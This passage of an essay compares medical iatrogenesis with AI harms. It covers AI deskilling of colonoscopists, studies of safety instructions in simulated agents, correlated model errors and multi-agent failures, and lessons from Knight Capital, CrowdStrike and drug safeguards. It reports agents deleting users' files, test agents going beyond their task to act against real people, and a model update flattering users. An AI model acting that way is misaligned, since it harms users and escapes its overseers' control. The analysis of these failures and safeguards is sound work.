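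Downloaded model weights are more like the CFCs inside old refrigerators than the CFCs in the air, because they do nothing until somebody runs them. People may abandon an old model within a year or two, whereas CFC-12 will stay in the air for generations. But an old refrigerator contains a fixed amount of gas that a technician can remove and destroy, while copying a model file costs almost nothing and nobody has a list of the copies.

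Publishing weights can still be the right choice. Outside researchers can examine a published model closely and may find faults that its developer missed, and people who depend on the model can keep using it if the developer changes its plans. But the developer needs to be more confident beforehand that the model is safe, because it can't stop the harm if that judgment is wrong.

Even after a developer withdraws a hosted model, the model's output remains. Switching off Lovable's agent, for example, would not have repaired the apps that already contained its faulty access check.

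## Can help weaken a whole society?

CFCs harmed people who had never bought a spray can, and Ivan Illich argued in *Medical Nemesis* (1976) that medicine can also harm people it never treats, by changing how a whole society copes with illness. He thought help could weaken people even when the advice was right, unlike the advice to prescribe flecainide or put babies to sleep on their fronts, which did harm because it was wrong.

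### Three levels of harm

Clinical iatrogenesis is direct injury by drugs, doctors or hospitals. Illich included injuries from tests that doctors order only to protect themselves against lawsuits. He also objected to hospitals describing negligence as "system breakdown", because this presented a moral failing as a technical problem. Illich had a point that such language can let negligent people escape blame, but blaming somebody can leave the danger in place, as the Institute of Medicine's example of undiluted drugs showed.

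Social iatrogenesis is ill health that results from the way a society organises medicine. Illich explains it through what he calls a radical monopoly, which leaves people unable to do something for themselves, whereas an ordinary monopoly only controls who sells a product. When planners build a city around cars, for example, walking to work stops being practical, no matter who makes the cars. Illich thought hospitals had similarly made homes unsuitable for birth, sickness and death. He also thought medicine discouraged political protest, because workers whose jobs made them ill became patients instead of campaigning for better jobs.

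Cultural iatrogenesis is the loss of people's own ways of facing pain, illness and death. Illich believed that people who see health as a product supplied by experts lose the ability to bear suffering. For example, a family that might once have known how to sit with a dying grandparent now calls an ambulance because nobody knows what else to do.

The levels reinforce one another because the usual remedy for harm from medicine is more medicine. Illich compared this to fighting pollution with devices that also pollute. Each new safeguard needs new experts, and people come to depend on those experts too. He named this loop after Nemesis, the Greek goddess who punished humans for acting like gods. He thought people, rather than experts, would have to break the loop by taking back some of their own care and using the law to limit doctors' monopoly.

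### How well has the argument held up?

Illich claimed that medical treatment had never contributed significantly to longer life. By his figures, New York's death rate from tuberculosis fell by more than 90% between 1812 and the years just before antibiotics became routine. Nearly 90% of the fall in children's deaths from scarlet fever, diphtheria, whooping cough and measles between 1860 and 1965 also came before antibiotics and widespread immunisation. He attributed most of the decline to better food. These figures are a good reason not to credit doctors with the fall in deaths during the nineteenth century, but they provide little evidence about what medicine could do later.

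He also made medicine's contribution look smaller by defining it narrowly. He accepted that smallpox vaccination and midwives' use of soap had improved health, but didn't count them as medical care because they could work without professionals.

Some of his predictions failed. He thought blood pressure drugs would do far more harm than good to most of the millions of Americans offered them, but large trials have since shown that these drugs prevent strokes. He also reported a forecast that American men's life expectancy would keep falling. Instead, it rose by about seven years over the next four decades, partly because treatment improved and fewer men smoked.

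Illich's claims about society and culture are harder to test. The most convenient measure he could find of medicine's hold on people was the share of their income they spent on it. Before 1950, they spent less than a month's pay on it each year, and by the mid-1970s they spent between five and seven weeks' pay. But spending would rise whether medicine was making people helpless or curing more of them. A careless follower of Illich could also make the theory impossible to refute by treating patients' complaints as proof of harm and their gratitude as proof of dependence.

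Dependence can also be worthwhile. People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin to stay alive. Dependence is less worthwhile if the supply is unreliable, or if people give up an ability they will need when it fails. Dependence itself therefore matters less than what people gain from the help and what they would lose without it.

### Removing harmless polyps

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for the first two kinds of harm from AI, because researchers have measured how doctors perform with and without AI. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

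*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of this software, reports that the software increased the removal of hyperplastic polyps by 39%. These polyps are usually harmless, and the review warns that removing more of them may lead to unnecessary procedures, laboratory costs and worry without preventing cancer.

This increase in treatment has been measured, but nobody has shown how many patients it injured. Removing a small polyp is usually safe, but a few patients bleed, so removing many more harmless polyps will probably injure somebody. The software also helps doctors find more adenomas, and that benefit could easily outweigh the harm. Long-term studies haven't yet established whether finding more small growths reduces deaths from bowel cancer, so the number of polyps found is still a surrogate outcome.

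### Doctors who got used to AI

Social iatrogenesis would require people to become less able to manage without the software, which goes beyond injury to patients. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for an early sign of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

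The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4%. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one more patient in every 17 than before.

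The doctors may have searched less actively once they were used to the software pointing things out. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. A change in attention would also explain how such experienced doctors got worse within months. Attention may be easier to recover than a lost skill.

But the study was observational, and the software wasn't the only thing that had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or busier doctors could explain some of the fall. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but nobody had recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062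 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. That gives some hope that the doctors were mostly missing less serious growths, though advanced adenomas are rare enough that a real change could have gone unnoticed.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma. The table gives the share of patients in whom doctors found what each study counted.

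| | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group clearly improved or worsened by the end. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a lasting fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, so a modest loss is possible.

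Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the software, since it didn't improve their detection rate and some doctors in the study found its alert sound disturbing. The less experienced doctors also had more practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

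Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors can improve a lot in that time for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and concluded that those who had trained with AI performed better later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. It is therefore reasonable to worry about a lasting loss, but nobody has confirmed one yet.

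### How a trial can hide dependence

The Polish results also show a weakness in some randomised trials of AI. Before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Once it was in use, they found them in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the last two figures suggests that AI helped by 2.9 percentage points. Yet doctors using AI did 3.1 points worse than they had before it arrived, although chance could explain that difference.

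Assigning patients at random doesn't solve this problem if the same doctors treat both groups. The software may have changed how those doctors work even when they aren't using it, so the patients they examine without it may no longer show what care was like before. A better trial would assign whole hospitals at random and leave some without the software long enough to see how their doctors' performance changed.

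A hospital that saw only the first comparison might turn the software on for every patient. Its doctors would then get no practice without it, and if their unaided performance got worse, the software would look even more necessary. Illich described this kind of loop, and it could happen without anyone making an unreasonable decision. Keeping some sessions free of AI might not prevent it, because the Polish doctors still worked without AI nearly half the time.

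Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how often doctors have to work without AI. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate from 30% to 35%, but the rate without it falls to 24%. A hospital's overall rate would still rise if it used the software in more than 55% of its colonoscopies. If it used the software in 99% of them, the rate would average about 34.9%, and most patients would be better off. But a doctor who then moved to a clinic that couldn't afford the software would have a detection rate of 24%, compared with 30% before AI was introduced.

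None of this yet amounts to a radical monopoly. The Turkish pupils who did badly after losing their chatbot had learned less mathematics, but their school could still teach it. The programmers who withheld tasks from METR because they didn't want to do them without AI are a closer match, though their reluctance doesn't show that they couldn't. Researchers could look for two developments that would be more serious: employers setting deadlines that only people using AI can meet, and medical schools no longer teaching doctors to work without it.

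### What would count as a cultural loss?

If AI caused Illich's third kind of harm, people would lose their own ways of getting through grief, loneliness or a hard decision. Counting how many people talk to a chatbot after a death wouldn't show that this had happened, because some of them have nobody else to talk to, and others may talk to their friends as well.

Better evidence would be that bereaved people cope worse without a chatbot than similar people did before chatbots existed, and that their neighbours no longer know how to help them. Researchers could compare communities that took up chatbots at different times, asking bereaved people how they coped and who visited them. The researchers would have to decide beforehand what result would count against the theory. For example, if people coped equally well and had as many visitors, chatbots would have added to the old customs without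 replacing them.

Cultural iatrogenesis from AI is still a hypothesis. Nobody can have strong evidence for it yet, because chatbots came into wide use only after late 2022 and customs around death usually change over generations. Tests of how well doctors find polyps or pupils solve equations don't show whether it is happening, since a person can lose a skill at work and still know how to comfort a friend.

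### Can safety measures make AI less safe?

Hiroki Fukui, the psychiatrist who tested the AI document reviewers, treats sex offenders. He has seen patients learn to describe their remorse fluently without changing their behaviour, and he suspects that something similar happens to AI models. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), he argues that efforts to align models can themselves do harm.

This claim differs from the one about colonoscopy software, and the two can call for opposite remedies. If a chatbot's help causes harm, such as by telling a parent to give a child too much medicine, stricter safety rules might prevent it. But a rule against discussing overdoses can itself cause harm if it makes the chatbot refuse to tell a parent what to do about swallowed pills, and that rule may need loosening.

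Fukui ran 1,584 simulations, most of them with Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. In each, ten AI characters lived in a closed facility under an authority figure, and over 15 turns the scenario introduced sexual pressure, punishment for those who resisted, and enforced silence. Some characters had a short safety instruction telling them to refuse coercion and protect vulnerable people. Fukui varied how many had it, then counted key words and passages of private thought to calculate two scores:

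- Collective pathology = private thought + sexual content − protective speech
- Dissociation = private thought + protective speech − sexual content

Each part measures how far a simulation was above or below average. In English, the pathology score fell from 1.27 when no character had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did, so the instruction seemed to work. In Japanese, the score rose from −0.52 to 1.00. The instruction lowered the pathology score in eight of 16 languages and raised it in the other eight, but the average rise was small enough to be due to chance. The dissociation score rose in every language except German.

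Fukui then tried to correct the Japanese result by telling characters to address people by name. The characters used more names but often kept the same message, as in "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together", and the pathology score didn't improve. He considers the instruction a treatment that made the patient worse.

The scores don't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose a safety instruction increases protective speech by one unit, reduces sexual content by one unit and leaves private thought unchanged. The pathology score would fall by two, but the dissociation score would rise by two, so an instruction that worked as intended would appear to cause dissociation. The pathology score has a similar problem, because it rises when characters think privately more often. Differences in private thought accounted for the split between the two groups of languages, which didn't differ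 clearly in sexual content or protective speech.

The refusal rate, a more direct measure, suggests the opposite. When the scenario enforced silence, 74% of Japanese characters refused if all ten had the instruction, compared with 52% if none did. Fukui replies that these refusals appealed to the group and didn't defend a particular victim. That could matter, because saying "let's all get along" does little to protect someone under attack. But about 89% of protective remarks in Japanese were of this kind with or without the instruction, so the instruction didn't cause the pattern.

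The Japanese rise also didn't appear in two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. Fukui found it in an exploratory study that he hadn't preregistered, although his abstract describes all four studies as preregistered. He wrote the safety instruction in English for every language and concedes that mixing languages may have caused the Japanese result, which would be a simpler explanation than Japanese culture.

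A second paper by Fukui (2026), also called *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, applies Illich's three levels to models more explicitly, using 262 simulations with four characters each. In some simulations, a filter blocked one character's remarks about sex. In seven of eight combinations of model and language, the pathology score was higher when the filter was secret than when everyone knew about it. The secret filter also blocked more remarks than the open one, though both worked the same way. Fukui compares this to clinical iatrogenesis because the filter seemed to provoke the talk it was meant to stop.

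For social iatrogenesis, he points to characters who analysed a wrong privately but did nothing about it. The simulation partly built in this result, because a character who used a turn to think privately couldn't also speak or whisper. He also devised the dissociation score after seeing the pattern he used it to describe. His evidence for cultural iatrogenesis is weaker still. He suggests that models may become unable to imagine any ethics outside their safety rules, but a rise in a word-count score over seven simulated days can't show that.

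Both papers tested written instructions. Alignment training had already shaped every model, including those that received no extra instruction, so the simulations can't show what that training did. They also included no people, so they can't show that anyone was harmed. Developers still have reason to test a safety instruction in every language their users speak. Repeating the Japanese simulations with the instruction in Japanese would be an easy first step.

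## Do speed and scale make mistakes easier or harder to correct?

A developer can rewrite a bad safety instruction in minutes, whereas experts took decades to withdraw the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Software is quicker to correct, but it also does more before anyone corrects it. A simple model weighs one effect against the other:

Harm before correction = actions per day × average harm per action × days until somebody notices and stops it

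Giving steroids for head injuries is an example of a slow mistake. Doctors did it for about 30 years, and the CRASH trial found about 3.2 extra deaths per 100 patients. The number of patients is unknown, so suppose one country treated 10 a day. A software malfunction at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, is an example of a fast one. It disrupted the firm's trading for about 45 minutes in 2012.

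| | Actions per day | Harm per action | Days until stopped | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | 10 patients | 0.032 deaths | 10,950 | about 3,500 deaths |
| Knight Capital | 128 million trades | $115 | 0.031 | about $460 million |

The two errors can be compared by number of actions, though not by harm, because deaths and dollars aren't comparable. Knight stopped its error about 350,000 times faster than the doctors stopped theirs, but by then its software had made 4 million trades, while the doctors had treated about 110,000 patients.

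Faster work therefore does more harm unless detection speeds up by the same factor or the work becomes more accurate. Suppose a clerk edits 200 customer records a day and damages 1 in 100 by following a bad rule. If a supervisor notices after 10 days, the clerk has damaged 20 records. An agent following the same rule edits 20,000 records a day, so it has damaged 200 even if the supervisor notices after one day. To keep the damage to 20, the supervisor would have to notice within about two and a half hours, or the agent would have to damage only 1 record in 1,000.

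Speed may not matter, however, if the damage itself triggers the response. A system that halts after 20 customer complaints will halt after 20 complaints whether they take a month or a minute. Speed is dangerous when the response has to wait for a set time, for instance because somebody reads the complaints only on Monday mornings.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock trading, reconstructed the accident in its 2013 case *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

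Knight was updating the software that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a switch that had once turned this function on. When orders arrived on 1 August with the switch set, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old function.

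That function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. The function now had no counter to stop it, and it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight had good chances to catch the fault. Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they came in. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At the accident's average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to react.

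Once the market opened, senior staff saw the account filling up but couldn't quickly tell why, because it also held shares from other sources. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a sudden fault, but here it made those servers run the old function too, which spread the fault to the whole system.

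### Three delays

Three delays determine how long an error lasts: the harm has to appear, somebody has to trace it to its cause, and people have to change what they do.

At Knight, the harm appeared almost at once, and the main difficulty was tracing its cause. With front sleeping, the deaths were visible from the beginning, but nobody pooled the early studies that pointed to the cause. With CFCs, the harm took decades to appear, and the gases stay in the air long after factories stop making them.

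Shortening one delay in correcting a mistake may achieve little. If a fault takes a day to notice, two weeks to trace and a month to fix, an alarm that detects it instantly saves one day out of about 45. Computers can speed up the search for a cause, but they can't make a slow harm appear sooner, and people still have to agree to change.

A change in practice can also fix too little. In October 2011, ten months before the accident, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added a line to a checklist. According to the SEC, it didn't consider more broadly whether it could stop its other systems from sending bad orders. Correcting the fault that has just caused harm is quicker and much easier to finish than searching for similar faults.

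### Quick to stop, slow to repair

The model leaves out any damage that continues after the faulty action stops. CrowdStrike sells software that protects Windows computers from attack. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company explains that it released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new methods of attack. The update crashed computers running the software.

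Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests it ran in March and withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

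Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't received it but did little for those already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by the afternoon of 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal. Even short repairs add up at this scale. If each affected computer had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the total would have been more than 2 million hours.

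Knight lost more money than it needed to because nobody stopped the software sooner. CrowdStrike stopped its update fairly quickly. An even faster response would have helped, but most of the disruption came from how long the crashed machines took to recover.

### Files deleted faster than anyone can react

Being able to recover matters even more when an agent deletes files. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a developer's claim that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. At that rate, about 470 files a second, a user who saw it start and took ten seconds to stop it would have lost about 4,700. The claim rests on one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted. At PocketOS, a single command caused the loss, and watching the agent would not have helped once it had sent the command.

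*Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in November that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. The mistake sounds as bad as the others, but it did little lasting harm because Baude recovered the files from copies on Dropbox, an online storage service. This too is one person's account, though he is named.

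The Swedish production company Mastiff was less fortunate. It lost the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, weeks before the première. Landymore (2026) relays two accounts in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the files. Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the channel TV4, blamed human error and denied that an agent had acted independently. Landymore points out that her denial doesn't rule out an agent acting on somebody's instructions.

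Both sides agree that the edit is gone and that the company must make it again. Lindqvist adds that the backup failed and the raw footage survives. The two sides dispute what caused the deletion, but not why it did so much damage. A working backup would have made it a minor incident, whatever the cause.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Speed is one reason that a single error can reach many people. Another is that thousands of users may rely on the same model.

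Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 1% chance of misjudging a dangerous combination of drugs. If they judge independently, about 10 will get it wrong, and the chance that even 30 will is negligible. Now suppose 1,000 clinics rely on one AI model, which has a 1% chance of being wrong about that combination. Most likely no clinic gets it wrong, but there is a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of errors is 10 in both cases, but the shared model makes it far more likely that everyone is wrong at once. A patient who goes to another of these clinics for a second opinion would also get the same model's judgment again.

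Doctors aren't fully independent of one another. They read the same textbooks and attend the same conferences, which is how so many came to prescribe flecainide. Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because the wording of a question and some built-in randomness affect the reply. The difference in independence between doctors and model copies is therefore one of degree, and researchers have begun to measure it.

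Researchers have mostly compared the errors of different models, which one might expect to vary more than those of copies of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

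Models may make the same mistake because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. Tieman and Markou allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a study of 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the mistakes of the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. They then scored the pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. Pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167, while pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086. Part of the overlap above chance may only reflect that some questions are hard for every model.

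Asking several models and taking the majority answer can fail to correct mistakes even when the models' errors only partly overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this method with 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was correct on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse partly because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

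Averaging forecasts has the same weakness. If n equally good forecasters make errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves r + (1 − r)/n of the original error variance (a standard measure of how widely errors spread). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions about world events to three models from different companies and found an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three such models removes only about 15% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.2, in the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, averaging three would remove about 53%.

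The contrast with people is probably exaggerated. When an event surprises everyone, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so even people who never consult each other make correlated errors on yes-or-no questions. A fair comparison would measure how correlated people's errors are on the same questions. Spiro tested models from the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones may differ.

Some pairs of models seem to fail differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared where models went wrong across 62 tasks. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, while the average correlation within a group of weaker models was 0.90. Buying models from two companies may therefore provide an independent check, but it doesn't guarantee one, so a hospital that wants one model to check another should measure how often the two make the same mistakes on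 its own cases.

### When every user has an agent

Agents can also cause harm together even when none of them has made an obvious mistake. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) set up 77 situations in which several users wanted something from one shared resource. In some runs each user had a separate agent, and in others a single agent served everybody.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another. Many of the separate agents did nothing, and the problem got worse in larger groups. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen.

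Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the single Opus 5 agent succeeded 85% of the time and the separate agents 70%. In 80% of the cases where a patient went without a timely appointment, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information usually wasn't the problem. A manager tracing such a failure might find a reasonable decision in each agent's log.

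The experiments used situations designed to create conflict, so they don't show how often agents fail this way in ordinary use. But conflict over shared resources is fairly common, and better agents won't necessarily remove it. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) argues that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm a group depends on how much of the resource is available per agent.

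A further difficulty is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they have the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers gave each of nine agents a different number, so that otherwise identical agents had some basis for choosing differently. With Gemini, the average number of completions per group rose from about 5.0 to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number made little difference. The method didn't work with Anthropic's Haiku, which made the same choice throughout.

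### One repair for every copy

Similarity between agents spreads errors, but it can also make them easier to correct. A clinic with 50 human receptionists would have to retrain each of them, and some would forget. Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent in the clinic the same extra instructions. Agents were to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering an alternative, act on information that came through another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic situations, the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent without those instructions.

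Shared errors are easier to find as well. An examiner would have to test 1,000 doctors individually to find each one's blind spots, but if 1,000 clinics use the same model with the same settings, one well-chosen test can reveal a fault in all of them. A report of one patient's bad experience can also protect all the others, but only if it reaches somebody who can change the model.

Software also keeps records that medicine rarely has. The SEC could establish what Knight's servers did and when, while the harm from steroids came to light only through a large trial. But a log records what an agent did, and may not show how that affected people. Knight's log captured the harm because the trades themselves were the harm. If an agent gives thousands of people slightly bad advice about their medicines, its log will contain the advice but nothing about their health. The software's speed doesn't help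 investigators find that kind of harm, and they may need a trial as slow as CRASH.

Companies can also withdraw a faulty product quickly, as OpenAI did within days of releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. However, a correction also reaches everyone at once. CrowdStrike sent out its faulty update through the same channel it would use for a repair, and Knight's attempted repair spread the fault from one server to eight. By contrast, a doctor who changes a prescription wrongly harms one patient, who may come back to complain.

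Speed and scale make a mistake easier to correct when the harm soon shows up in records that somebody checks and users can restore what they lost. They make it harder to correct when the harm is slow, permanent or unrecorded, because many more people will have encountered the same fault before anyone notices it.

### Evidence about last year's models

Models change while researchers are still testing them, so careful evidence ages quickly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, although it is about possible misuse. It reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus.

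In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of tasks. About half of the participants had AI, and the rest had just the internet. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two new models came out during the trial, on 7 and 18 August, and the researchers added them for the last few weeks. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn that the results are a limited guide to the present, because there are newer models and users have become better at using them.

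METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would more than triple in the six months between the end of a trial and its publication.

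*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible error could more than double or more than halve them. So the pace of change is better established than the level models have reached. A longer horizon in software also doesn't mean that a model has improved equally at guiding a beginner through hands-on laboratory work.

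A drug stays the same while researchers test it. Flecainide was the same molecule when its trial began in 1987 and when the results came in 1989. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold during a trial that long. Researchers could keep testing the original model, but most people might be using a different one by the time the trial ended.

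Old results do not necessarily overstate the danger, even if newer models make fewer mistakes, because users can leave agents alone for longer as the agents become able to do longer jobs. If a new model makes half as many mistakes per action but takes four times as many actions before anyone checks its work, it will make twice as many mistakes between checks.

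## Which medical safeguards worked, and which would work for AI agents?

Checks on an AI agent matter more the longer it works between them. Medicine has tried various checks on drugs and doctors for decades, with mixed results. One programme greatly reduced a deadly kind of infection, while a surgical checklist that seemed to halve deaths in eight hospitals made no clear difference in a hundred others. A safeguard is also an intervention, and it can fall short for the same reasons a treatment can.

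### Starting small and stopping early

Drug trials put more people at risk only as evidence about the drug accumulates. A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. If nothing alarming happens, researchers try it on perhaps a few hundred patients, and then on hundreds or thousands in randomised trials.

In large trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate. The doctors treating the patients usually don't know who is getting the drug, so their hopes can't affect what they record. The committee can find out who is getting it and can recommend stopping the trial, as happened in CAST and CRASH.

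The committee needs to fix its stopping rule in advance, because checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the committee stops the trial if the difference between the groups is so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. The committee would wrongly stop 5% of such trials if it looked once, and about 14% if it looked five times at even intervals. Committees therefore tend to demand much stronger evidence early in a trial, though they often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

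The AI counterpart is staged release, in which a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and watches what happens before giving it to the rest. CrowdStrike promised to do this after its faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers. If it had started with 1% of those machines and stopped the release when it noticed the crashes, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Staging a release helps only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. A developer who releases an update to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone at weekly intervals will catch a crash, but probably not a faulty access check like the one Lovable's agent wrote. Somebody also has to watch the right outcome. OpenAI first tried its flattering update on a small group, who seemed to like it. A company deciding whether to halt its own launch has money at stake, which is why outsiders make that decision in drug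 trials.

Tests can need a stopping rule too. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access while testing their hacking skills, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, narrowed the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs live (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it could resume most of its testing. The pause came only after the agents had acted against real people, so the limits on access probably matter more than the decision to stop.

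### Why reports caught thalidomide and missed Vioxx

Even a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approving them, a practice that grew out of the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It harmed about 10,000 babies in the womb, many of whom had very short limbs or none. In 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz and the Australian obstetrician William McBride each linked the injuries to the drug, and the company withdrew it in Germany that November. In 1964 Britain launched its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects.

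Such reports work well for an injury as strange as thalidomide's, because a doctor who sees two or three cases will wonder what they have in common, but badly when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 because it was easier on the stomach than older drugs. In a large trial published the next year, about 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected people's hearts, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no placebo group.

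A later trial did include a placebo, because Merck wanted to know whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. Patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would have seen about one extra event every three years, in patients old enough to have heart attacks without the drug.

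A deleted database is like the injuries from thalidomide because it is unusual and the victim soon looks for the cause. Slightly worse advice about medicines, or code that is a little harder to maintain, is more like the harm from Vioxx. Users won't report it because they won't notice it. A developer could look for such harm by leaving a random few per cent of willing users on the old model and comparing how the two groups fare. The developer would still need data on users' health or accounts, which its logs don't record. It may also prefer a comforting explanation for any difference, as Merck did.

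### The checklist that seemed to halve deaths

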